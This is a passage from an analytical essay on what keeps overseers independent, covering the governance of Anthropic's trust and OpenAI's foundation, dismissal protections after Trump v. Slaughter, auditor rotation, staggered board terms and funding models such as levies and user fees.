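The other three directors depend on the general shareholder vote, which the founders control. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1 per cent of that vote. If a majority of the founders cannot agree, that share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the votes of the ordinary shares. Lichtenberg reports that the founders' share lapses if fewer than three of the seven remain in their company for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date. Amazon and Google, two of the largest outside investors, hold shares that carry no general vote.

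A body that appoints most of a board can lose its majority when one of its seats falls vacant. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, found that one of the trust's four board seats was empty in early October, after a director had resigned in May. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who could break a tie under the rules at the time. Nobody above a self-renewing board can insist that it fill a seat, so a deadline for appointments would be a useful addition to its charter.

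The trustees have limited influence between appointments. The company must tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model, and loops presumes this lets the trustees respond through the directors. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, under the S-1, the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. A trustee who disagrees with the release of a model can advise against it or help replace directors, but cannot stop it directly.

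### Who can overrule the trustees?

In 2023 there were three ways to amend the trust, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could do so, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a board majority.
- A large enough supermajority of stockholders could act without the trustees.

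The article defends the last route as "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees. This defense has some merit, since a self-renewing group of five could become foolish or corrupt, and without an override nobody could remove it. The required supermajority would also grow over time, as the company's technology became more powerful. But investors could also use the override against good trustees who had annoyed them. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders might be able to overrule the trustees, and that too little detail had been published to tell.

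For years, few details were public. Early in October 2026, loops could find no override in the company's certificate of incorporation and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Later that month, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, still described the trust's terms as undisclosed. Without those terms, outsiders cannot tell from the list of names whether a trustee has a permanent veto or whether investors could override that trustee next month.

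The S-1 shifted attention from investors to the company's founders and employees. It provides for another class of shares, for employees other than the co-founders, that carries votes only on certain matters. A month earlier, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described these votes as planned tie-breakers on some issues. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the filing, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

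On that reading, the founders need the staff's support, which limits them. Many employees joined Anthropic because they worry about the dangers of AI, and they know far more about its models than a pension fund would. But employees usually also own ordinary shares, and a decision to hold back a model could cost them money. In a dispute over safety, the trustees' position would depend on people who work for the company the trustees oversee.

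No public dispute has yet tested this. The trust's publicly visible work consists mostly of appointments, which management has welcomed. When the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board, Anthropic published praise from its president, Daniela Amodei, who later also praised the choice of Stubbs as a trustee. This could mean that the trustees and managers want the same things, or that the trustees avoid candidates who would cause trouble.

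Mowshowitz also doubts the trustees' expertise, and regards the trust as a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trustees as having backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but the four in place in October fit the last three fields better than AI safety. Limited expertise in AI safety may matter less for choosing directors than for testing models, but the trustees still have to judge whether the directors are handling technical risks well.

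Another difficulty is that nobody has defined success. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, cites experts who think the company has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when public benefit becomes costly. The trustees could then remove directors who put profit first, but they would have to decide for themselves what counts as doing so. In 2023 the Harvard forum described Anthropic's arrangement as "a kind of modest experiment", which still seems fair.

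### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity. That charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors of the company that grew out of it. The foundation's own directors choose their successors.

In November 2023 four of OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the legal power to remove him, but they gave the public little further explanation. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors left the board. Adam D'Angelo is the only member of the board at the time who still holds a seat, according to Inside Philanthropy.

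No shareholder could have voted these directors out, but they lost their seats because the company could not run without its staff, and the staff sided with Altman after the directors removed him. Altman took part in the negotiations over their successors, so for a few days the party being overseen had a strong say in who sat on a self-renewing board. He rejoined the board in March 2024, after an outside law firm reviewed the affair.

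Better public evidence might have won over more of the staff, or it might have made little difference, since many employees were about to sell shares whose value depended on the company's survival. The case matters to anyone relying on Anthropic's employees to protect its trust, though the two workforces may differ.

### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI's founding as a charity gave two state officials a say that they lack over most companies. The attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, can take charities to court if they abandon their purpose. In October 2025 the two agreed not to oppose OpenAI's plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the plan, counts 20 concessions that they obtained in return. Several concern who oversees whom:

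- When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore stockholders' financial interests, according to the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025).
- The foundation has approval rights over safety and security decisions, and can halt the release of a model.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors had to be people who do not sit on the company's board, and one of them had to be the chair of its Safety and Security Committee. This condition comes from Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).
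- OpenAI must give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes in its governance.

The Safety and Security Committee is a committee of the foundation's board, so its members come from a board that chooses its own directors. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, chairs it, and D'Angelo is a member. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked on AI standards for the US government, has since joined both the foundation's board and the committee. The foundation made him only a non-voting observer on the company's board, in keeping with the rule on separate directors. He was also one of Anthropic's first five trustees. Few people have the knowledge these posts require, which makes it harder to find candidates with no ties to the industry.

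With only two separate directors on a foundation board of eight, the other six could all sit on the company's board too. They would then decide, as foundation directors, whether to stop a release they had approved as company directors. Altman was on both boards when the restructuring took effect. The rule does ensure that the leader of the safety committee has no vote on the company's commercial decisions, and a separate director probably does the most good in that role.

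The coalition Not For Private Gain had campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) still called the outcome "inherently contrary" to OpenAI's charitable mission, but also a substantial improvement on the original proposal. The coalition regards the mission-only rule as the most important concession. But the rule is hard to police, because a director who favours an early release to please investors can easily give a reason connected with the mission, such as keeping ahead of less careful competitors.

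OpenAI tells its critics that the foundation remains in control and that the committee's authority covers the whole organisation, including the company. Outsiders will find it hard to judge how firmly the committee uses that authority, because if it privately asked for another month of testing, the result would look like any other delay.

The company's charter also requires the foundation's consent for any change that would disproportionately harm the foundation's special voting shares. That protects the foundation from the company's other shareholders, but not if the foundation's own directors agree to give up power. In that case, the objection would have to come from the attorneys general, who are elected officials OpenAI did not choose and who can go to court over a broken promise. Meta and Anthropic have made no comparable public agreement about their overseers.

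## Terms of office and dismissal

In 1789 James Madison proposed that the Comptroller of the Treasury, who would settle the American government's accounts, should serve for a fixed number of years unless the president removed him sooner. According to the Supreme Court in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), this would have made the comptroller depend on the president, who could dismiss him, and on the Senate, whose consent he needed for another term. Madison wanted both kinds of dependence, but they are the two main ways an overseer can lose independence after a good appointment. A trusted auditor may soften a report to avoid dismissal or to win another term.

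### A single long term

Limiting overseers to one term removes the prospect of reappointment. The US comptroller general serves a single 15-year term, and Britain's Comptroller and Auditor General serves a single ten-year term. In 2010 European governments replaced the renewable six-year terms of judges at the European Court of Human Rights with a single nine-year term. Results from Italy's auditor lottery give some support to this approach, since replacing auditors who could still hope for renewal did the most good.

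A long single term also keeps a bad appointee in office longer. Suppose one appointment in five turns out badly, and a country can choose between a single 12-year term and a six-year term that is renewable once. With the single term, it should expect 2.4 years under a bad overseer in every 12. With the renewable term, it should expect 1.4 if whoever decides on renewal drops every bad overseer and keeps every good one, but 3.4 if the overseen party decides and keeps the bad ones and drops the good. These figures leave out any effect that waiting for the decision has on how overseers behave. That effect strengthens the case for a single term wherever the overseen party has influence over renewal.

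A long term protects whoever holds the post. Hungary's 12-year term gave the former governing-party politician who headed its State Audit Office the same security it would have given a fierce critic.

### The next job

Someone who leaves office at 55 will probably want to work again, and the body they oversaw may offer them a job. British law therefore bars a former Comptroller and Auditor General from working for the bodies the office audits until two years after leaving. Anthropic's trust had no such rule when one of its trustees became an executive of the company.

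A short ban reduces the temptation but doesn't remove it. After a two-year ban, an overseer with ten working years left could still spend eight of them in a lucrative job. The ban probably helps more than that suggests, because few employers will hold a job open for two years, and an informal promise is hard to enforce after so long. A ten-year ban would work better but would put off good candidates, especially young ones, unless the post came with a generous pension. Choosing people near the end of their careers avoids the problem at less expense, but leaves fewer candidates.

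### Making companies change auditors

An accounting firm can audit the same client for decades. Arthur Andersen had audited Enron for about 16 years when Enron collapsed. The European Union now generally makes listed companies, banks and insurers change their audit firm after ten years, though countries may allow 20 if the company puts the audit out to tender. The United States requires only that the partner in charge change every five years, so the firm can stay indefinitely.

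A time limit reduces what an auditor stands to lose by reporting a fault. The client in the earlier example was worth 180 to its auditor, so the auditor gained from reporting only if the penalty for concealment exceeded 900. Under a ten-year limit, the client's remaining value is about 110 after the first audit, 74 after the fifth and nothing after the tenth. The penalty needed to make reporting worthwhile falls to 551, 369 and zero, respectively. The limit therefore helps most in the last years, when the auditor knows the client best. The auditor also knows that a competitor will soon take over and may find whatever the old firm missed or hid.

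A company loses expertise when it changes auditors. When GAO surveyed the largest American accounting firms in 2003, most of them expected a first-year audit under compulsory rotation to cost over 20 per cent more than later ones. Those firms had an interest in keeping their clients, but new auditors do have a lot to learn. Suppose an auditor finds half of all serious faults in each of the first two years and 80 per cent in each later year. Auditors would then find an average of 74 per cent under a ten-year limit, but only 60 per cent under a three-year limit. To report as many faults overall, auditors on the shorter limit would have to report nearly a quarter more of the faults they find.

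Changing only the audit partner costs less than changing the firm, because the firm keeps its files and most of the team. But the firm still wants to keep the client's fees. Changing the firm doesn't stop opinion shopping either, since the company usually chooses the replacement. South Korea addresses this by having the regulator assign many listed companies an auditor for three years after they have chosen their own for six.

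### The arithmetic of staggered terms

If all the members of a board leave together, the government in power at the time can choose the whole board. Staggered terms spread the vacancies out. If one seat falls vacant each year, a board of n members has terms of n years. A government then fills one seat a year, so when n is odd it needs (n + 1) / 2 years to appoint a majority.

| Board | Seats a four-year government fills | Seats needed for a majority | Does it gain a majority? |
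|---|---|---|---|
| 7 members | 4 | 4 | Yes, in its last year |
| 9 members | 4 | 5 | No |

In one term, a government would appoint four of the board's nine members, one short of a majority. A single death or resignation would give it a fifth appointment, and so would re-election. To prevent a government from appointing a majority over eight years, the board would need 17 members, and a board that large would find it harder to agree on a report.

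The table also assumes that a government can rely only on members it appointed. If members are loyal to a party, the result can reverse. Suppose two parties alternate in office every four years. A party that returns to power still has all four of its earlier appointees on the nine-member board, so it gains a majority with its first vacancy and keeps it for the whole term. On the seven-member board, some of its earlier appointees have already left, so it doesn't gain a majority until its last year. Where party loyalty is this strong, a limit on the seats any party can hold is a better safeguard than a larger board.

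Even when staggered terms work as intended, a new government with an honest plan to improve a failing board must wait years to carry it out. Staggering also protects a board only if the government cannot dismiss members before their terms end.

### Grounds for dismissal, and who decides

Many laws let a government dismiss an overseer only for stated causes, which in the United States are usually inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance in office. The overseer can then publish an unwelcome report without giving the government a lawful reason for dismissal, as long as a court can review the government's stated reason. The rule also protects weak overseers, because proving neglect takes evidence and time, and many governments would rather wait for the term to end.

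Who may dismiss an overseer can matter more than the permitted grounds for dismissal. According to the Congressional Research Service (2020), only the governors of the US Postal Service could remove its inspector general, and seven of the nine had to agree that there was cause. Because the governors also appoint the inspector general, this rule protects well against outsiders who want the inspector gone, but poorly when the inspector is investigating the governors. In the European Union, Parliament elects the Ombudsman and can request a dismissal, but only the Court of Justice can order one.

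Congress can remove the US comptroller general, who heads the GAO, by impeachment or by a joint resolution. The resolution must state a cause and needs either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The president can't remove the comptroller general alone. In 1986 the Supreme Court denied the GAO executive powers because an official whom Congress can remove is under Congress's control.

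If a dismissal needs another body's consent, a government can get around the rule by removing that body's members. The US government could remove the head of Voice of America, a government-funded broadcaster, only with an advisory board's approval. The Trump administration removed the board's members and then the director, Michael Abramowitz. The Yale Journal on Regulation reports that a court ordered the government not to remove Abramowitz and that an appeals court refused to suspend the order. The same method would work against an overseer, though Voice of America isn't one.

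A government can also abolish the post. Hungary replaced its data protection commissioner's office with a new authority in 2012, which ended Commissioner András Jóri's six-year term more than two years early. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that cutting his term short broke EU law, but by then most of the time he had lost had already passed.

### Thirty days' notice

A notice rule lets the government dismiss an overseer for any reason but requires it to give its reasons first. This gives legislators time to object and the overseer time to finish a report or warn the public. The notice rule is the mildest of these protections, and Congress chose it for inspectors general. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) describes them as independent, nonpartisan officials who look for waste, fraud and abuse inside federal agencies.

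The Inspector General Act of 1978 lets the president remove inspectors general, and at first required only that the president tell Congress why. A 2008 law added 30 days' notice. Law&Crime recounts that the reasons given for dismissals in President Trump's first term were little more than a loss of confidence, so in 2022 Congress demanded a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons".

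On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general (18 or 19 by other counts). AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump* reports that they received identical two-sentence emails citing "changing priorities". Among cabinet departments, only the inspectors general at Justice and Homeland Security kept their jobs, according to Lawfare. Congress had received neither notice nor reasons. The senior Republican and the senior Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote to ask for both, and CBS News reports that they had no answer when a court ruled eight months later.

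Eight of the inspectors sued, and in September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes ruled that Trump had broken the law by firing them. FEDmanager's *Federal Judge Rules President Trump Violated Law in Firing Inspectors General* quotes her as calling the violation "obvious". But she refused to reinstate the inspectors because they had not shown irreparable harm. The Act had guaranteed them only another 30 days in office, and she reasoned that losing those days was not irreparable, as Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) reports. Trump could also have dismissed them again after giving proper notice. At an earlier hearing, she had worried that the government might simply put them on leave during the notice period.

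Reyes's reasoning is hard to fault as law, but it exposes a weakness in notice rules. The less time a rule guarantees, the less a court has to restore when the government breaks it. The notice was meant to give Congress a chance to object, and Congress lost that chance, yet the decision depended on the harm to the inspectors.

The inspectors had also asked for back pay. Reyes paused that part of the case until the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*. In July 2026 she told both sides to prepare for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. If she awarded pay for only the missing 30 days, each inspector would get about a twelfth of a year's salary, which is too little to deter a president who wanted the inspectors gone.

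### After the dismissals

The administration left most of the posts empty for more than eight months, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025), and removed another Senate-confirmed inspector in October 2025. Acting inspectors fill such gaps, but they may have weaker protection against removal than confirmed ones. The 2022 law limits who can serve as an acting inspector. According to Lawfare, those limits are valid, but the notice rule is probably unconstitutional.

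Some of the permanent replacements are political allies. *Trump Fired the Watchdogs. Their Replacements Have a Different Mission* (2026), a press article reposted by the Office of Rep. Huffman, describes an inspector general, formerly a Republican congressman, who praised Trump and attacked the Democratic governor of California.

Inspectors general are also producing fewer oversight reports, and the average cabinet inspector's office shrank by 19 per cent between the end of 2024 and July 2026, according to Newhouse (2026), in *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval*. Katz and Alms (2026), in *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*, also describe cancelled reports and deleted web pages. The public gets less oversight whatever the cause, but staff cuts could explain much of the drop in reports even if every new inspector were scrupulous, so the drop doesn't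 show how far the dismissals themselves frightened anyone.

### Trump v. Slaughter

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, had much stronger protection. Its five commissioners served staggered seven-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

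Slaughter sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case in which the Supreme Court upheld the same protection after President Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, an FTC commissioner. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled against her by six votes to three and overruled the older case. Even the 1935 victory did not return Humphrey to office, because he had died during the lawsuit. His heirs collected the back pay.

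Chief Justice Roberts argues that the Constitution gives the executive power to one person, the president, and that the FTC exercises that power when it makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. He concludes that the president must be able to remove its commissioners at will, because otherwise they would be using the president's power without answering to the president.

The democratic argument for this is serious. Voters can't remove an FTC commissioner. If they dislike how the commission treats large companies, they can vote for a president who promises to change it, but under the old rule a president could inherit hostile commissioners and be stuck with them for years. The public had no remedy if those commissioners were unwise or biased, and the president could blame them for failures. The US Supreme Court wrote, "The diffusion of power carries with it a diffusion of accountability."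 It added that agencies protected from the president often end up more subservient to Congress, which controls their budgets and can summon their heads.

Justice Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Constitution does not mention removal, that the founders disagreed about it, and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) summarises both sides and notes that dozens of agencies have similar protections, which now look precarious.

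The accountability argument is strongest for officials who give orders to the public, such as the FTC's commissioners. It is much weaker for officials who only examine the government and report what they find, such as inspectors general, who can't fine a company or rewrite a rule. Voters can hold a president responsible only for what they know about, and a president who can dismiss inspectors has some control over what voters know. Inspectors can still do damage, for example with a baseless investigation of a political opponent, so someone should be able to remove them. The power to remove them could belong to a legislature, which voters also elect, instead of the president whose departments they inspect.

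The Court left some room for this view. It said that not every office Congress creates has executive power, and it cited an earlier case that contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely assist Congress. It did not say whether inspectors general have executive power. They work inside executive departments, which makes it harder to argue that they don't. The argument is stronger for GAO, which works for Congress.

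### The law in December 2026

The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, is an exception to *Slaughter*. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided on the same day by five votes to four, the Court relied on the distinct history of central banks in the United States to keep the rule that a president needs cause to remove the bank's governors. Bomboy (2026) explains in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* that the administration had claimed cause to dismiss one governor, Lisa Cook, but had not let her argue her case.

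The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also restrain a president's control of an agency by requiring a minimum number of members before a commission can act, or a supermajority for its decisions. These requirements would be risky for an overseer, because a government that wanted less scrutiny could dismiss enough members to leave the board unable to act, and then delay replacing them.

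*Slaughter* did not settle whether Congress may still protect lower-ranking officials from dismissal. This matters because an inspector general's auditors and investigators are mostly ordinary civil servants. The Justice Department dismissed Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor, in July 2025 and cited the president's constitutional powers. Civil service law allows such dismissals only for reasons that "promote the efficiency of the service", with notice and a chance to respond (Furman, 2026, *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*). In October 2026 Judge Furman rejected the argument that the Constitution overrides that law. Accepting it, he wrote, would "unsettle the very equilibrium" of the constitutional system (quoted in Wagner, 2026, *Judge*). Another judge has since let a dismissed immigration judge's similar challenge go ahead (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s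 Article II firing of immigration judge*). Both rulings come from trial judges, and higher courts may disagree.

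## Who pays the overseer

A government that wants to dismiss an auditor usually has to give a reason, which a court or committee may ask to see. Cutting the auditor's budget is easier. The auditor keeps the title and legal powers but can afford fewer investigations, and the government can say that everyone has to save money.

### Five sources of money

| Source | Who sets the amount | Who can cut it | What the payer gets |
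|---|---|---|---|
| Fee from the overseen party | The two sides by bargaining, or a rule | The overseen party, if it can change overseer | A report it needs, and perhaps a mild one |
| Industry levy | The overseer or a regulator, using a formula | Whoever approves the total | Customers' or investors' trust in the whole industry |
| Vote of parliament | Parliament, usually on the government's proposal | The parliamentary majority | Information about the government, which the majority may not want |
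| Endowment | The founder, at the start | Nobody, though bad investments can shrink it | Credibility |
| Central pool | Whoever runs the pool | Whoever runs the pool | An audit that outsiders have more reason to believe |

Most companies, including AI companies, pay their outside auditors. Paying an overseer does more harm when the payer can choose a different one. A restaurant that pays a fixed charge to the town's only hygiene inspector can't get a better grade by threatening to hire another.

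An endowment gives the overseer the most freedom but costs a great deal upfront. If a fund can safely pay out 4 per cent a year, an overseer with an annual budget of 30 needs an endowment of 30 / 0.04 = 750. Few founders will give that much. Meta's trust, for example, spends its capital and will need more. An endowed overseer can also become lazy with little consequence, and its income does not grow with the industry it oversees.

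A central pool can collect the money for oversight and pay the overseers, as in Gujarat's pollution experiment. This does little good if the overseen party still chooses the overseer, because that choice determines whom the pool pays.

### How a levy divides the bill

A levy is a compulsory charge on a whole industry, set by rule. Suppose an overseer has a budget of 30 and three firms share the cost by turnover. Each firm pays

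budget × (firm's turnover / total turnover)

Firms with 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the market therefore pay 15, 9 and 6. No firm can pay less by choosing a more lenient overseer, because firms don't choose the overseer and its findings don't affect what they pay. A firm that dislikes a report also can't reduce its share in response.

The firms can still lobby to shrink the overseer's total budget. Suppose a campaign costs 5 and would halve the budget. The three firms would save 7.5, 4.5 and 3, so the largest would gain even if it paid for the whole campaign. In an industry of a hundred equal firms, each would save only 0.15, and none would pay for the campaign unless a trade association split the cost among them. A levy therefore gives weaker protection where a few large firms dominate. Firms may also care much more about escaping scrutiny than about the levy, which would make lobbying worthwhile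 even for small ones.

If firms pay for the hours that inspectors spend on them, a firm saves money when an inspector leaves early, and the overseer earns more when an inspector stays longer than necessary. Basing the charge on turnover avoids both problems, but a careful firm then pays as much as a reckless one of the same size.

### When borrowers began to pay for ratings

A credit-rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors rely on the rating, so they are the principal, and the borrower that issues the bonds is the overseen party. For decades investors paid for ratings by subscription. Moody's began charging issuers instead in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. One common explanation is that photocopiers had made it too easy for investors to share ratings without paying.

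The four years between the two switches made a useful comparison possible. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, took corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978 and compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bond:

(S&P − Moody's, after July 1974) − (S&P − Moody's, before July 1974)

Moody's charged issuers throughout, so its ratings serve as the benchmark, like the towns still waiting for the lottery in Italy.

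When investors paid S&P, it gave lower ratings than Moody's. After issuers began paying, S&P's ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. The higher ratings reduced issuers' interest rates by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved the average issuer $51,000 a year in 1974.

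S&P raised its ratings only where the conflict of interest was greater, on bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. This is evidence against some innocent explanations, such as S&P learning more about borrowers once they became its clients, since we might then expect ratings to have changed more evenly across bonds.

The study covers one agency's switch half a century ago. It shows that S&P's ratings became more generous, but not that they became less accurate, since they may have been too strict before. The finding also depends on Moody's having kept its own standards steady when S&P began charging the same clients.

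More recent comparisons between agencies are less clear. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, compared three agencies that charge issuers with Egan-Jones, which charges investors. Of those three, S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. Neither way of paying consistently produced better ratings. The agencies also differ in staff, methods and reputation, which could easily hide an effect of the size found in the 1970s, so the two results don't contradict each other.

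Investors do not always want accurate ratings either. Some financial rules require investors to hold less capital against highly rated bonds, so an investor may like a high-yield bond with an inflated rating. In *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, Fazeli (2020) found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, which fits this motive. Having the principal pay works well only if the principal wants an honest answer, and here regulators were relying on the same ratings as the investors.

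Having overseers with different funders watch the same party may help. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality ...*, found that S&P's ratings of a company became more responsive to credit risk after Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, began covering it. An agency that rates a client too generously presumably looks worse when a rival publishes a lower rating.

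### A parliamentary budget in the UK

If a parliament pays for the audit of government spending, the government's majority may set the auditor's budget. The UK reduces this risk by keeping the National Audit Office (NAO) out of the Treasury's spending review. The Public Accounts Commission, a group of MPs, approves the NAO's budget instead. By law the commission includes the chair of the Public Accounts Committee and the Leader of the House, who is a minister, but its seven other members may not be ministers.

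For the financial year that began in April 2026, the National Audit Office (2026) asked for £112.9 million after deducting its income, a fall of 1.5 per cent in real terms, and set out the work the money would pay for. The Public Accounts Committee questioned the NAO's leaders about the request on 12 February, and its chair then wrote to the commission that the plans were appropriate (Public Accounts Committee, *National Audit Office proposed Main Estimate 2026–27*, 2026). The Treasury sent its advice in March. The commission approved the full amount, and the budget went to the Commons in April alongside those of government departments.

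The Treasury can argue in writing for a lower National Audit Office (NAO) budget, but it can't impose one. The budget documents that the NAO (2026) laid before the Commons show £350,000 for the salaries of the Comptroller and Auditor General and the NAO's chair. This money doesn't need the annual vote, so a Commons majority would have to change the law to stop the auditor's pay.

Not all the NAO's money comes from Parliament. It expected £40.3 million of other income, with £37 million from audits and related services and £3.3 million from rent. That is nearly a quarter of its spending. Its new audits include several newly nationalised train companies and Great British Energy, the state energy company, and it plans to charge many of the new bodies directly. These fees are less dangerous than those paid to a private auditor, as long as the audited body cannot negotiate the price or choose another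 auditor.

### The levy behind American audits

After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit companies. The board gets most of its money from a levy on the audited companies, whose shareholders benefit from good audits. The audit firms pay only registration and annual fees.

Companies pay in proportion to their stock market value, under the statute in Justia's *2021 US Code* (2021). According to the PCAOB's *Accounting Support Fee*, companies worth less than $75 million and investment funds worth less than $500 million generally pay nothing, while brokers and dealers pay a separate share. Refusing to pay is illegal. In 2026 listed companies and funds owed a total of $280.3 million, so one with 1 per cent of their combined value would have paid about $2.8 million.

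The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can reduce the budget of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), although no company can reduce its own share by complaining about an inspection. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) describes the process. The PCAOB outlines its plans in March, the SEC gives guidance, and the PCAOB submits a draft. The SEC responds in a "passback" letter, the PCAOB adopts a budget, and the SEC votes on it. The SEC can therefore influence the figure well before the vote.

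The PCAOB cut its 2026 budget by 9.4 per cent, to $362.1 million. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move* reports that the levy fell by a larger percentage, from $375.9 million to $306 million, and that the board expected to lose 47 posts. In November 2026 the board approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's approval (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). That budget would be about an eighth smaller than the one for 2025.

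In King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026), the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, defends this control as a crucial check on the board's considerable power over audit firms, and compares the levy to a tax on public companies. He has a point, because the companies cannot refuse to pay and voters do not elect the board. But the SEC's control also makes the levy less independent of politics than the formula suggests. After *Slaughter*, a president can probably dismiss SEC commissioners at will, and so could influence the levy without asking Congress.

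The White House budget office has less control over the money. It applies the automatic cuts in a 2011 deficit law to the PCAOB, even though the board is funded by a levy rather than general taxation. These cuts withheld $20.6 million in 2026. The board got back the $22.8 million withheld in 2025, so the cuts mostly delay the money by a year.

### What drug companies buy

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines, and since 1992 those companies have paid much of the cost. In the year to September 2026, the fee for submitting a new drug with clinical data was about $4.7 million. Companies also pay a yearly fee for each prescription drug on the market, which brings in about four-fifths of all fee revenue. Industry pays for roughly two-thirds of the FDA's work on human medicines.

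A company owes the fee whether the FDA approves or rejects its drug, and it has no rival regulator to turn to. But companies have more influence as a group. The law behind the fees expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates with the industry over what it will do with the money. These talks mainly produce deadlines. For most new drugs, the FDA aims to decide within ten months of accepting the application for review, or six months for priority drugs. The current agreement lasts until the end of September 2027, and the FDA must send Congress its proposals for the next one by mid-January.

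The fees paid for more reviewers, and decisions came faster. In 2002 GAO reported that the median approval time for standard drugs had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The share of new drugs that were later withdrawn for safety reasons was about 3.1 per cent in the eight years before the fees and 3.5 per cent in the eight years after. With so few withdrawals, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

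The FDA's review deadlines are more worrying than the fees. In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were several times as likely as other drugs to leave the market later for safety reasons or to need a severe new warning. The FDA disputed some of the data, and harder cases may simply take longer to review. But hurried reviewers could well miss problems, and rejecting a drug would also have met the deadline.

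Faster approval also saves lives. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster access to new drugs had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that patients had lost at most 56,000 to drugs that the FDA approved under the scheme and that later proved unsafe. On those figures, the scheme was good for patients. But it gave the companies more say than patients had in how the FDA works, and Congress could have paid for the extra reviewers out of taxes and set the deadlines itself.

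### A regulator whose director would not ask

Congress tried to protect the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees banks, lenders and debt collectors, from annual budget fights. Under the 2010 law that created the bureau, its director asks the Federal Reserve for the amount "reasonably necessary" to do its work, up to a cap. Goodwin's *Court Rejects DOJ Office of Legal Counsel Funding Theory* (2026) explains that the money comes from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings". The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. But it had already ended the director's protection against dismissal in 2020, according to The Washington Times (2025), so the president could fire the person who requests the money at will.

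In November 2025 the Justice Department's legal advisers concluded that "earnings" meant profits. The Federal Reserve had been running at a loss, so under this reading it had no earnings from which to fund the bureau. The bureau's acting director, Russell Vought, who was also President Trump's budget director, stopped requesting money from the Federal Reserve and asked Congress instead, with no assurance of getting any.

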